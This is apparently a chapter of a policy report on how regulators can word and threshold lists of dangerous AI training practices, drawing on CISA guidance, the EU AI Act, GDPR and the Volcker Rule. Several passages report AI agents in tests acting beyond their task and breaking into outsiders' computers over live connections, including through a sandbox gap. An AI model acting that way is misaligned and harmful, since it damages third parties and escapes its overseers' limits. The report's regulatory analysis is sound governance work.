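Once a regulator has decided which practices to list, it has to describe each one so that inspectors and developers interpret it the same way. "Agents on the live internet are dangerous" is too vague. One engineer could think it includes an agent that downloads a software package once a week, another could think it includes only agents that browse freely, and an inspector might disagree with both.

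### The parts of an entry

An entry has six parts. The activity is what the developer does, preferably something that leaves traces, such as training, connecting or copying. The actor is the company responsible for the activity, which matters when several companies share the work. The conditions are the circumstances in which the entry covers the activity, including any numerical limits.

The missing safeguard makes the activity suspect. Companies routinely train agents and connect computers to the internet, but the combination becomes dangerous when nothing stops the agent from acting on a stranger's computer. If the drafters don't specify the missing safeguard, the entry will cover careful developers as well as careless ones. The exclusions then name similar-looking activities that the regulator doesn't mean to cover.

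The last part of an entry is the evidence an inspector would look for, such as network settings or a contract. This evidence shows only whether the developer's activity matches the entry. The rebuttal covers whether the developer has made the activity safe enough.

### CISA's list of bad practices

CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024), a voluntary list for companies whose software supports critical infrastructure, is a good model for the form of an entry. CISA (2024) chose the practices it considered most dangerous and pressing, and took public comments until 2 December of that year. After receiving 78 comments, the two agencies published a second version, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), with 13 entries instead of 10.

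Most entries describe a practice and call it dangerous in one sentence, then recommend what to do instead and link to further guidance. The entry on default passwords, for example, concerns releasing a product for critical infrastructure in which every unit has the same password and nothing requires the customer to change it at set-up. An inspector could check this by trying the same password on two new units and going through the set-up.

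The 2024 description of this practice did not say whether customers had to change the password. Read literally, it covered a product that came with a shared password but made every customer replace it before use. CISA and FBI corrected other entries too. One covers software that puts whatever a user types directly into an operating system command, which can let an attacker take control through a web form. In 2025 the agencies added a note excluding programs designed to let people type commands. They also clarified that the 30-day deadline for repairing known flaws runs from the day a repair for the affected component becomes available, which is fairer to a manufacturer that depends on another company's component.

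The first version of this list needed these revisions even though specialists wrote it about mistakes the software industry has long understood. An AI regulator should expect its own list to need more.

Some exceptions require the manufacturer to do something else instead. The agencies want products to support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But the extra step could delay a doctor in an emergency room, so a medical device manufacturer may use other protections if it publishes a threat analysis. Similarly, a manufacturer that thinks a known flaw can't be exploited in its product should publish its reasons. Publishing them is close to a small rebuttal, though nobody has to approve it.

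Both versions state that leaving a practice off the list doesn't mean the agencies endorse it or consider its risk acceptable. That statement is enough for a voluntary list, but a binding list also needs the general duty behind it.

The list also contains phrases such as "in a timely manner" and "reasonable effort", which do little harm while compliance is voluntary. But Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reported that stakeholders saw the guide as a possible starting point for making software companies legally liable. If lawmakers used it that way, companies would have good reason to dispute those phrases in court.

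### The AI Act's conditional prohibition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

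A prohibition based on capability alone could have covered many ordinary image tools, so a new paragraph, 1a, limits it. A provider may not put a system on the market if it is intended to produce such material. For any other system, the prohibition applies only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse. A business that uses someone else's system breaks the prohibition only if it uses the system to produce the material.

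"Adequate" is harder to define. The European Union gives examples of safeguards in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. They include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. But the article itself requires them to "reliably prevent" it. If an inspector obtained two prohibited images in 10,000 attempts, the provider could argue that it had sufficiently reduced the likelihood, and the inspector could answer that the safeguards had not reliably prevented the material.

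William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends that providers keep a written assessment of what their systems could foreseeably produce, evidence that they have tested their safeguards, and a process for acting on reports of misuse. It suggests that a provider relying only on contract terms would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new points. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

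The table divides one entry from each list into the same six parts.

| Part | CISA and FBI: default passwords | European Union: image tools not intended for intimate material |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Releasing a product | Putting a system on the market or into service |
| Actor | The software manufacturer | The provider |
| Conditions | The product serves critical infrastructure; all units share a password | The material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome |
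| Missing safeguard | Set-up does not require a new password | No reasonable and adequate measures to prevent the material and correct misuse |
| Exclusions | None in the entry | Material made with consent; edits that do not increase exposure |
| Evidence | Not stated, but the product itself would show it | Not stated; William Fry suggests assessments, test results and a process for reports |

The password entry is easier to apply because two inspectors with the same product would almost certainly agree. But it is also more likely to become outdated, since a manufacturer could invent an equally careless login method that it doesn't cover. The European wording should last longer because "reasonable and adequate" can become more demanding as safeguards improve, though this leaves providers somewhat unsure what it requires today.

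The European test of foreseeable output suits image tools better than agents. An inspector can give an image tool the same request many times and count the results. In AISI's hacking exercise, even Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in only a minority of its runs. Reproducing this behaviour might take an inspector many runs, and each run on a live connection would put outsiders at risk. An entry on internet access should therefore depend on whether the agent can reach outside computers, which an inspector can check before a run begins. The European approach to safeguards could be more useful where no single feature of the set-up separates good practice from bad, as with training on tasks that reward cheating.

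### When the wording stops tracking the danger

A regulator usually can't write the danger itself into a rule, so it names a feature that tends to accompany the danger and is easier to check. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls the failure of such a substitute *misspecification*. The rule may be overinclusive (covering harmless activity), underinclusive (leaving out harmful activity), or both.

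The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to try to settle a dispute over copying music at home. People could make copies, but the price of digital recording equipment would include royalties. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in households and wrote detailed rules for them. It also excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives from the definition of a digital musical recording.

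Congress had wanted to control digital copying, but the rule it wrote was about tape recorders. These never became popular, and people began to copy music from their computers instead. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the Rio copied files from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they thought its wording left them no choice.

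American export controls on AI chips had a similar weakness. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to stay within the limits and legally sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. These were still useful for training advanced models, which the department had wanted to prevent. It announced new rules covering them in October 2023.

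Safety tests can fail in the same way. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that measurements become less reliable once developers optimise for them, and that replacing each unreliable test with a better one treats a general problem as a series of local ones. If an entry exempted any activity whose sandbox passed a particular test, developers would work to pass that test, and a good score would gradually become a less reliable sign that the sandbox was secure. It is therefore better to use test results as evidence of security than to write them into the entry's definition.

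The Institute recommends avoiding substitutes where possible and otherwise stating the rule's purpose in the rule itself, so that a court can use it to interpret doubtful words. It admits there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, although courts have relied on them in some important decisions. A one-sentence clause takes almost no effort to add, so an AI regulator should probably include one in every entry. Such a clause would not have fixed the problem in the 1992 Act, which excluded hard drives too plainly for a statement of purpose to help much.

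### Drafting the internet entry

A regulator that was in a hurry after the accidents of 2026 might write this:

> Giving an agent in training access to internet content on the developer's own systems is presumed unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise.

Suppose a developer copies several million web pages onto its own computers, disconnects those computers from the internet and lets its agents read the copies. The agents can't affect anyone outside, but the pages are still "internet content", so the developer would have to file a rebuttal. OpenAI replaced live access with stored pages, and under this wording the change would not have taken it off the list. Nevada made this kind of mistake in 2011, when it defined self-driving cars so broadly that the law covered many new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The state had to repeal and replace the law.

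The draft also fails to cover some dangerous cases. A developer could pay a contractor to run the agents in the contractor's test environment with a full live connection. The agents would be just as able to break into other people's computers, but the draft would not apply because they would not be acting from "the developer's own systems". The words "in training" also exclude tests, although AISI's agents acted against outsiders during a test.

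These faults arise because the draft describes where the pages came from and who owns the computers. The danger depends on which computers the agent can reach, so a corrected version would start from that. The wording below is only an illustration, and no regulator has proposed it.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To keep agents in training or testing from acting on the computers or accounts of people who have not agreed to take part |
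| Activity | Running a tool-using agent to train it, to test it or to collect data for training |
| Actor | A covered developer, including when another company runs the agent for it or gives it the results for use in training |
| Conditions | The agent has a route to a live computer outside the test environment, directly or through another agent, program or company |
| Missing safeguard | The developer has not installed a barrier, beyond the agent's control, that blocks everything the agent tries to send along that route |
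| Exclusions | Stored pages and simulated websites, if a request for a missing page produces an error; outside computers whose owners have agreed in writing, if the agent can go no further from there |
| Evidence | Network settings; records of outgoing traffic; contracts with test providers; a harmless test message to a server that the inspector controls |

The entry now covers the contractor's live environment but not the stored copy. The exclusion for stored pages is conditional because some systems fetch a page from the live web when they don't have a copy. Every live request sends information to someone else's computer, and some requests trigger actions there, even if developers call the system "read-only".

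The entry covers any developer without a barrier that blocks everything, including one that lets its agents reach a few approved addresses through a monitored gateway. That developer would have to file a rebuttal offering the gateway as evidence. The regulator could save paperwork by following the European model and excluding anyone with an adequate gateway, but it seems safer to have somebody look at the list of addresses first, because an approved address can be a target too. Developers may well approve open-source sites, since agents download software from them, and one of AISI's agents targeted an open-source project.

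The wording covers only a developer that has installed no full barrier, so it excludes one whose barrier turns out to have a gap, as in the Hugging Face breach. A separate entry on weak isolation should cover such gaps, because the inspector would look at different evidence, namely how the developer had tested the barrier before relying on it.

Before publishing an entry, the regulator could describe a dozen set-ups to some engineers and some inspectors, have each group decide separately which ones the entry covers, and compare the answers. Public comments can reveal the same faults in the wording, as they seem to have done for CISA, but the faults are easier to fix before companies have started to rely on it.

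### Splitting the work or moving it

Some developers will arrange their work to fall just outside even a well-drafted entry. One way is to split it into parts that each stay under a limit, and the clearest precedent is American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The government defined a supercomputer by its speed and raised the limit several times as ordinary machines improved. By the end of the decade, buyers could link many smaller computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, although no single machine in it exceeded the limit. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

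A developer could split agent training in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, the attempts at tasks and the updates to the model can happen at different times. The developer could let agents work on the live internet for a month, call this data collection, and then train the model on the records with the connection switched off. The drafted entry covers this because it includes running an agent to collect data for training. A developer could also divide one large run into many small ones, each below a numerical limit. The regulator could prevent this by counting together all runs that use versions of the same model or contribute to the same one. That would sometimes combine the work of largely unrelated teams, but the developer is well placed to explain when this has happened.

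Specific rules against known methods of avoiding the list are easier to enforce than a general clause that disregards any arrangement made mainly to avoid it. A regulator might prefer the general clause because it would cover methods nobody has thought of yet, but it requires proof of motive, and a developer could complain of a lack of fair notice. The general duty is still available for methods that the specific rules don't cover.

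Moving the work to a partner is harder to deal with. The drafted entry applies when a contractor runs the agent for the developer, and also when an independent company runs it and hands over results for training. If the regulator covered only work done "on behalf of" the developer, the two companies could write a contract stating that the partner acted for itself. Even with the broader wording, the logs the inspector needs are on the partner's computers. The regulator could make the developer responsible for getting them, and require a developer that can't produce them to file a rebuttal as if the connection were live.

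The entry could also cover too much. Thousands of businesses connect commercial models to the web and test their own products, and none of them should count as part of a frontier developer's training programme merely because they report a bug to it. The words "for use in training" are meant to exclude them, but a developer that trains on customers' ordinary conversations would still be a difficult case. The regulator might have to limit the entry to results that the developer had arranged to receive.

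The best place to hide the practice may be another country. The entry can apply to a covered developer wherever its computers are, so a Californian company would gain nothing by renting a data centre abroad. But the regulator may have no power to inspect or fine a separate foreign company. The regulator could require a rebuttal before anyone used the resulting model at home, but by then the agents would already have been on the internet and could have harmed people in any country. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, another paper that the Institute lists, treats the incentive to move to places with looser rules as one of four reasons for states to cooperate. It finds strong benefits from international oversight of companies that rent out computing power, which would help here because a large training run needs many computers wherever it happens.

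### Exempting safety research

Safety researchers sometimes need to do what a list discourages. They switch off filters to see what a model can do, or put an agent in a situation where it might misbehave. If the law makes these tests too slow, developers may not learn about dangerous behaviour until customers report it.

Exempting "safety research" from the internet entry would be a mistake. The Hugging Face breach and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed came from tests, and AISI was doing safety research when its agents attacked outsiders. The exemption would therefore exclude the cases that justify the entry. Companies could also relabel product work as safety research, since measuring how well a new agent can hack is a study of both a risk and a product.

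The European prohibition has a narrower exception. Point (bb) doesn't apply where national law recognises a defence for legitimate work with child sexual abuse material. The recitals include in such work red-teaming and evaluation of whether a system complies with the prohibition. A tester can therefore rely on the exception for a specific task where national law allows it, but a general interest in safety is not enough. Point (ba) has no matching exception, though testers could presumably use pictures of adults who have consented.

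Most research on agents wouldn't need an exemption from the drafted entry. The entry doesn't cover experiments on simulated networks, including those in which AISI measured how often GPT-6 Astra attacked targets beyond its task. It also doesn't cover experiments on computers whose owners have agreed, provided the agent can't reach any others. University researchers working with small models would normally be below the coverage threshold.

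For the few studies that need live access, the regulator could approve a named experiment for a fixed period on a shorter filing. It could copy CISA's condition for medical devices, which lets a manufacturer omit one safeguard only if it uses others. The researchers would have to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, monitor the runs in real time and give a named person the authority to stop them. AISI's July exercise would not have met the first two conditions, so even an experienced team would have to make changes.

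An entry written for developers would probably not cover a government testing body. The legislature should apply the same conditions to that body separately, because the owner of a damaged server suffers the same harm whether the agent belonged to a company or to the state.

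## Setting thresholds when the danger is uncertain

The draft entry on internet access applies to "a covered developer" but sets no minimum size for the practice, so it would cover a single agent that fetches one live page. The regulator still has to set one threshold for which developers are covered and another for how large a practice must be before the entry applies. If the second threshold is too low, a large developer will have to file a rebuttal for every minor experiment.

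### Which developers to cover

A legislature can define a covered developer by its training compute, its revenue or spending, or its models' capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for covering large AI developers as companies, preferably using their spending to decide which ones qualify. The table compares the main tests.

| Test | Example | When the developer knows the answer | Main weakness |
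|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | Before training | Misses capable models that need little training compute |
| Revenue | More than $500 million the previous year, for California's stricter duties | After the year ends | Misses a developer with rich investors and few customers |
| Spending | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | When it sets its budget | Misses smaller developers of dangerous models |
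| Capability | Ability to help someone make a biological weapon | Usually after training | Gives developers a reason not to test |

*Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so a developer that uses 5 × 10^25 operations has extra duties under the EU law but none under SB 53.

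Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before a run begins, which matters for a list that is mostly about training. A compute threshold also spares developers who stay below it the burden of regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends a threshold of 10^26 operations on the ground that few companies can train at that scale, and they do it only once or twice a year.

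There is much less agreement on the right number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify compute thresholds. One would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, another above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27. The strictest would ban runs ten times smaller than those the EU merely regulates. The proposals have different aims, which may explain part of this thousandfold spread. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no machine learning research identifies 10^26 as the point where models are likely to become catastrophic. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 mostly defended that figure as a rough way to capture the next generation of models.

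### Why a fixed compute figure decays

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the number needed falls about threefold a year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 10^25 about two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and at the highest rate the same tenfold reduction would take less than seven months.

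Meanwhile, the leading developers keep spending more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives growth rates of 3.5 times a year for the cost of training frontier models and 1.37 times a year for the operations a dollar buys, which together imply that the largest runs grow almost fivefold each year. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses dangerous models that were trained efficiently and covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. If a dollar kept buying 1.37 times as many operations each year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $21 million in five years. California's legislators anticipated this and amended SB 1047 to cover only models that had also cost at least $100 million in computing.

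Developers can also make a model more capable without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways: using more compute for each answer a finished model gives, training a small model on a larger one's output, and fine-tuning an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, was better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

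It's also becoming harder to say what counts as training compute. Developers generate training data with models, restart crashed runs, and try techniques that turn out to add nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute for each of these should count. They also ask whether the law should cover a model below the threshold if a model above the threshold designed it. Two states could use the same threshold but answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not the other.

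The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a full vote in Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). But it would have to lower the threshold to keep up with more efficient training and raise it to keep ordinary companies out. *The Closing Window* adds that lowering it can't work forever, because a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

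### The case for covering developers

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would avoid these problems by basing the threshold on a company's spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators who aren't engineers can follow a budget more easily than a count of operations.

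This suits a list of practices particularly well, because many of the practices aren't tied to a single model. A company that guards an algorithmic secret badly, or fails to vet employees who could sabotage its safety systems, is doing something dangerous whatever the size of its latest model. So is a developer that runs hundreds of small agents together, even if each agent is below any compute threshold.

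Ball and Ramakrishnan give two good reasons not to use capability tests to decide which developers the law covers, even though such tests look more direct. Experts still dispute which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and a developer that comes under the law only when it finds a dangerous property has a reason to stop looking. Capability tests make more sense within an entry on the list, because a developer that the law already covers can't escape its general duties by refusing to test.

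Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one for some purposes, and with so few frontier developers, this would be easy to spot. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the more serious objection that a spending test will miss dangerous models developed by companies behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

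A list of practices would probably work best if it covered any developer that exceeds either a spending threshold or a compute threshold, counting related companies together. The compute threshold would then be a backstop for catching a company that trains a huge model on a small budget, so it would matter less as that threshold became outdated. *Beyond Training* similarly describes compute as a useful first screen but not as a way to govern what happens after training. Biological models need separate treatment, since the ones in AISI's filtering experiment would fall below both thresholds. An entry on publishing weights could set its own, lower coverage threshold for such models.

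### A listing rule from error costs

For covered developers, the question becomes how dangerous an activity has to be before listing it does more good than harm. A simple calculation with error costs can help. Take one instance of the activity, such as one training run with a live internet connection, and define six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the instance is unsafe.
- *H* is the harm if an unsafe instance goes ahead.
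- *L* is the loss from stopping a safe one.
- *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay.
- *s* is the share of safe instances that the review clears.
- *e* is the share of unsafe instances that the review clears by mistake.

Assume that stopping an unsafe instance costs nothing beyond *c*. If the regulator doesn't list the activity, every instance goes ahead and the expected loss is *pH*. If it does, somebody always pays for the review. The review also wrongly stops some safe instances and wrongly clears some unsafe ones, so the expected loss is

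*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*L* + *peH*

Listing is worthwhile when this is less than *pH*. Rearranging gives the rule:

List when *p* > [*c* + (1 − *s*)*L*] / [(1 − *e*)*H* + (1 − *s*)*L*]

The numerator is the average loss from putting a safe instance through review. The denominator is mostly the harm that review prevents when an instance is unsafe. A flat ban has no review and clears nothing, so *c*, *s* and *e* are all zero and the rule becomes *p* > *L*/(*H* + *L*).

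The next table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, with *c* = 2 and *L* = 50. Each percentage is the lowest chance of danger at which the rule is better than doing nothing.

| Rule | If *H* = 5,000 | If *H* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption with a good review (*s* = 0.8, *e* = 0.2) | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| Flat ban | 1.0% | 20% |
| Presumption with a review that can't tell safe from unsafe (*s* = *e* = 0.8) | 1.2% | 24% |

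With a good review, each safe instance costs an average of $12 million, which is $2 million for the review plus a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million. When *H* is $5 billion, the review prevents an average of $4 billion of harm for each unsafe instance. It's therefore worth reviewing more than 300 safe instances for each unsafe one, so the threshold is only 0.3%. When *H* is $200 million, the review costs the same but prevents an average of only $160 million of harm, so unsafe instances have to be far more common before listing the practice is worthwhile.

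The ban prevents all of the harm instead of 80%, but costs $50 million per safe instance instead of $12 million, so its thresholds are about three times higher.

The review that can't distinguish safe instances from unsafe ones refuses one in five at random. It works like a ban on a fifth of developers, plus a $2 million fee for everyone. Whatever numbers are chosen, this review is harder to justify than the ban, because the fee always raises its threshold above the ban's.

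Suppose developers plan 1,000 such runs, ten of them are unsafe (so *p* is 1%), and each unsafe run would cause $5 billion of harm. Without any rule, the total loss is $50 billion. A ban causes a loss of $49.5 billion, almost as much, because it stops 990 safe runs. The good review reduces the loss to $21.9 billion, but the useless one raises it to $51.9 billion.

Even when the review is good, a ban can be better than a presumption. With *H* at $5 billion, the ban becomes the better rule once *p* passes about 3.7%, because the harm from the unsafe runs that the review lets through then exceeds the value of the safe runs it saves. This fits the Dutch division between a grey list and a black list. A regulator would leave the least dangerous practices unlisted, presume the more dangerous ones unsafe, and ban the worst.

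The value of *L* matters as much as the danger. OpenAI maintains that frontier training doesn't need a live connection. If so, stopping a safe run with live access might cost only $5 million, since the developer could use stored pages instead. With a good review and *H* at $5 billion, the threshold for listing falls to about 0.07%, and above 0.2% a ban is better than the presumption. This supports OpenAI's decision to rule out live access in its own training. But testers and smaller companies may have more to lose. A presumption lets them make their case, and a developer with little to gain doesn't have to file.

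The same approach can produce a practice threshold. If each attempt by an agent carried a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, a run's total risk would reach 0.3% after about 3,000 attempts, and the regulator could list live access for runs with at least that many attempts. However, nobody knows the real chance per attempt. The calculation also leaves out some effects, including the extra benefit that developers who expect a review may make their runs safer before they file.

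### What the record says about *p*

The closest thing to a measured rate comes from AISI's hacking exercise, in which agents took unrequested actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent and shared one underlying rate, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4.5% to 14.4% (Wilson's method).

Even the bottom of that interval is far above 0.3%, but it would be wrong to use any of these percentages as *p*. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 10 runs. The 122 runs also weren't independent, since some agents built on earlier agents' work, and they didn't all have the same rate, since only two models took any of the actions. An ordinary training run, without a hacking task, might be much less likely to go wrong.

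None of the 122 runs caused serious harm. Under the same simplifying assumptions, that result is consistent with any true chance of serious harm up to about 2.4% per run. The threshold in the example was 0.3%, so the data can't show whether the practice belongs on the list. It would take about 1,000 runs without serious harm to be reasonably confident that the chance is below 0.3%, and running agents on the live internet that many times would itself endanger outsiders.

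The size of an instance matters too. One of AISI's runs was a single exercise, but a training run can include many attempts. If each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, a training run with 10,000 independent attempts would have about a 9.5% chance of causing it at least once.

The break-ins of 2026 show that *p* isn't zero. To calculate a rate, a regulator would also need to know how many similar runs ended without trouble, and developers don't seem to publish that number. A regulator could require every covered developer to report it, which would take little effort and would improve every later decision about the list.

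### Rare large losses and divided experts

The harm *H* is even harder to estimate, because a few very large losses can dominate the average. Suppose that 99 out of 100 unsafe runs each cause $10 million of damage and the other causes $500 billion. The average is then about $5 billion. But a regulator that had seen 20 unsafe runs would have an 82% chance of seeing only small losses. In that case, it would set *H* at $10 million and, under the rule, list the practice only if at least two-thirds of all instances were unsafe.

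So the damage so far is a poor guide to *H*, and the regulator has to rely partly on expert judgment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, which it attributes to the pace of technological change. It also notes that existing standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrower systems.

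A regulator can act before it knows which experts are right. For a given *H*, expected losses rise linearly with *p*, so it can use a weighted average of the experts' estimates. If half its advisers put *p* at 0.01% and half put it at 2%, the average is about 1%, and the practice belongs on the list even though half the advisers think it isn't worth listing. If the regulator gives the more worried group a tenth of the weight, the average drops to about 0.2% and the practice stays off. The regulator should publish the weights it used, since they may affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

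Advisers who give a high *p* may also give a high *H*. In that case, the regulator should multiply each adviser's *p* by their *H* and then average the products. If it averages *p* and *H* separately before multiplying, it will understate the danger.

### Precaution and its limits

Some people would say that the uncertainty is itself a reason to list a practice. If a harm might be enormous and irreversible, good evidence could come only after the disaster has happened. Listing a safe practice by mistake is also easier to discover than leaving off a dangerous one, because developers will file good rebuttals to the listing, while the regulator may learn of the omission only from an accident.

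A regulator guided only by precaution wouldn't know where to stop. If *H* is $5 trillion, the threshold in the example falls to three in a million. One could easily imagine a three-in-a-million route from almost any engineering practice to a catastrophe, so nearly everything would go on the list.

An overbroad list also harms people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs and services. They argue that a business might have had to write these documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A list of AI practices could similarly delay harmless experiments, including some that would have made models safer. *L* should include the value of that safety work, although a regulator could easily forget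 to count it.

Too many filings would also make the reviews worse. Suppose reviewers have so many trivial cases that they clear only 60% of safe instances and let through 40% of unsafe ones. With *H* at $5 billion, the threshold rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, so each unnecessary entry makes the rest of the list harder to justify.

Some developers may move the work abroad. If half of the unsafe runs that the regulator refuses go ahead in another country, the effective value of *e* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the threshold doubles to 0.6%. The home country also loses the work and the chance to monitor it. This objection is weaker for an entry on live internet access, because few companies would move a data center to keep a connection they say they don't need.

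The precautionary argument is strongest when a route to harm has been demonstrated and the main uncertainty is how often the harm happens or how bad it could get. Live access meets that condition, because agents have already broken into outside computers. When the route is only a guess, a duty to notify is a better precaution, because it gathers evidence and burdens safe developers much less.

### Counting risk factors in data protection law

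European data protection law has to deal with a similar problem. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must assess the effects of processing personal data before it starts if the processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The regulation gives three examples and makes clear that there may be others. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), from the EU's advisory body on data protection at the time, turned this phrase into nine criteria:

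1. Scoring or profiling people
2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
3. Systematic monitoring
4. Sensitive or highly personal data
5. Processing on a large scale
6. Matching or combining datasets
7. Data about vulnerable people, such as children, patients or employees
8. New technology, or new ways of using it
9. Processing that can stop people from using a right, service or contract

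In most cases, processing that meets two of the criteria requires an assessment. A company that monitors its employees' computers meets two, because the monitoring is systematic and employees are in a weak position to object. An online magazine that emails a daily digest to its subscribers meets only the large-scale criterion, so it doesn't normally need an assessment.

An organization may decide that meeting one criterion is enough to require an assessment. It may also decide that its processing isn't high-risk despite meeting two or more, but then it has to document its reasons and include the views of its data protection officer. For example, the Working Party doesn't expect an assessment from a doctor who practices alone, even though the patient records look sensitive and concern vulnerable people.

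A rough rule is more acceptable here because its consequences are mild compared with those of a presumption that stops the activity. The organization does the assessment itself and must consult the authority only if high risks remain afterward. However, skipping a required assessment can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher, complained that virtually all processing would need a small preliminary assessment to find out whether it needed a full one. That is a fair criticism of any threshold that depends on judgment. European regulators are still trying to make the system easier to use. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, adopted a standard template for the assessments, according to its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).

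An AI regulator could count features of a test or training run in the same way. The features might be a live connection, switched-off filters, a task that involves hacking, a model the developer hasn't released, and no monitoring. AISI's July exercise would have had at least four of the five. The test that led to the Hugging Face breach had at least two, the hacking task and the unreleased model, so a rule that applied to any test or run with at least two features would have covered it, even though OpenAI believed its sandbox was closed.

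But a simple count gives every feature the same weight, even though a live connection is probably more dangerous than an unreleased model. A rule of two would also cover most serious security tests at a frontier developer. The rule should therefore be used to trigger a duty to notify rather than a presumption that the practice is unsafe, which should require a more specific list entry.

### The Volcker Rule's sixty days

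American bank regulators tried a numerical presumption and later dropped it. The Volcker Rule bars banks from *proprietary trading*, which roughly means short-term trading for their own profit. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary banking, because both involve buying and selling securities and the difference often lies in the bank's purpose. In December 2013, five agencies adopted a rule under which they presumed that a purchase was for short-term trading if the bank held the financial instrument for fewer than 60 days or passed on substantially all of its risk within that time. The bank could rebut this presumption by showing, from all the facts and circumstances, that it had bought the instrument mainly for some other purpose.

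The presumption was too broad. The Federal Reserve's text of the 2019 revision gives the example of a foreign branch of an American bank that buys a government bond that matures in fewer than 60 days, because local regulators require it to hold such assets. The bank isn't speculating, but it can't hold the bond for 60 days. Banks also triggered the presumption when they corrected mistaken trades or arranged swaps related to customers' loans. Some commenters told the agencies that the presumption was hard to rebut, and several asked for guidance on how to do it.

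Others thought the rule was too narrow. The campaign group Occupy the SEC wanted the agencies to treat every position bought or sold within 180 days as trading, or at least to extend the presumption to 180 days.

The agencies first proposed to replace the short-term purpose test with one based on how banks account for their assets. Commenters objected that the new test would cover more than $400 billion of debt securities that banks held as available for sale, and the agencies dropped it because it would have covered long-term investments too. They also dropped a proposal to presume that a trading desk was complying if its gains or losses stayed within $25 million over 90 days. Critics had warned that banks could stay under the limit by splitting trades among several desks.

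The final rule of November 2019 reversed the presumption. If a bank holds an instrument for 60 days or longer and keeps a substantial part of the risk, the agencies now presume that the bank did not buy the instrument for short-term trading. Shorter holdings carry no presumption either way. Banks subject to a separate rule on capital for market risk no longer have to apply the short-term purpose test. The changes took effect on 1 January 2020, and banks had another year to comply, according to the OCC's *Volcker Rule* (2019).

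Berkovitz, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Volcker Rule Amendments* that the five agencies, including his own, had never sought comment on the reversed presumption. Better Markets (2019), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that bank supervisors would now have to prove that longer-held positions were speculative, and that this would be extremely difficult because the new rule also let banks keep fewer records.

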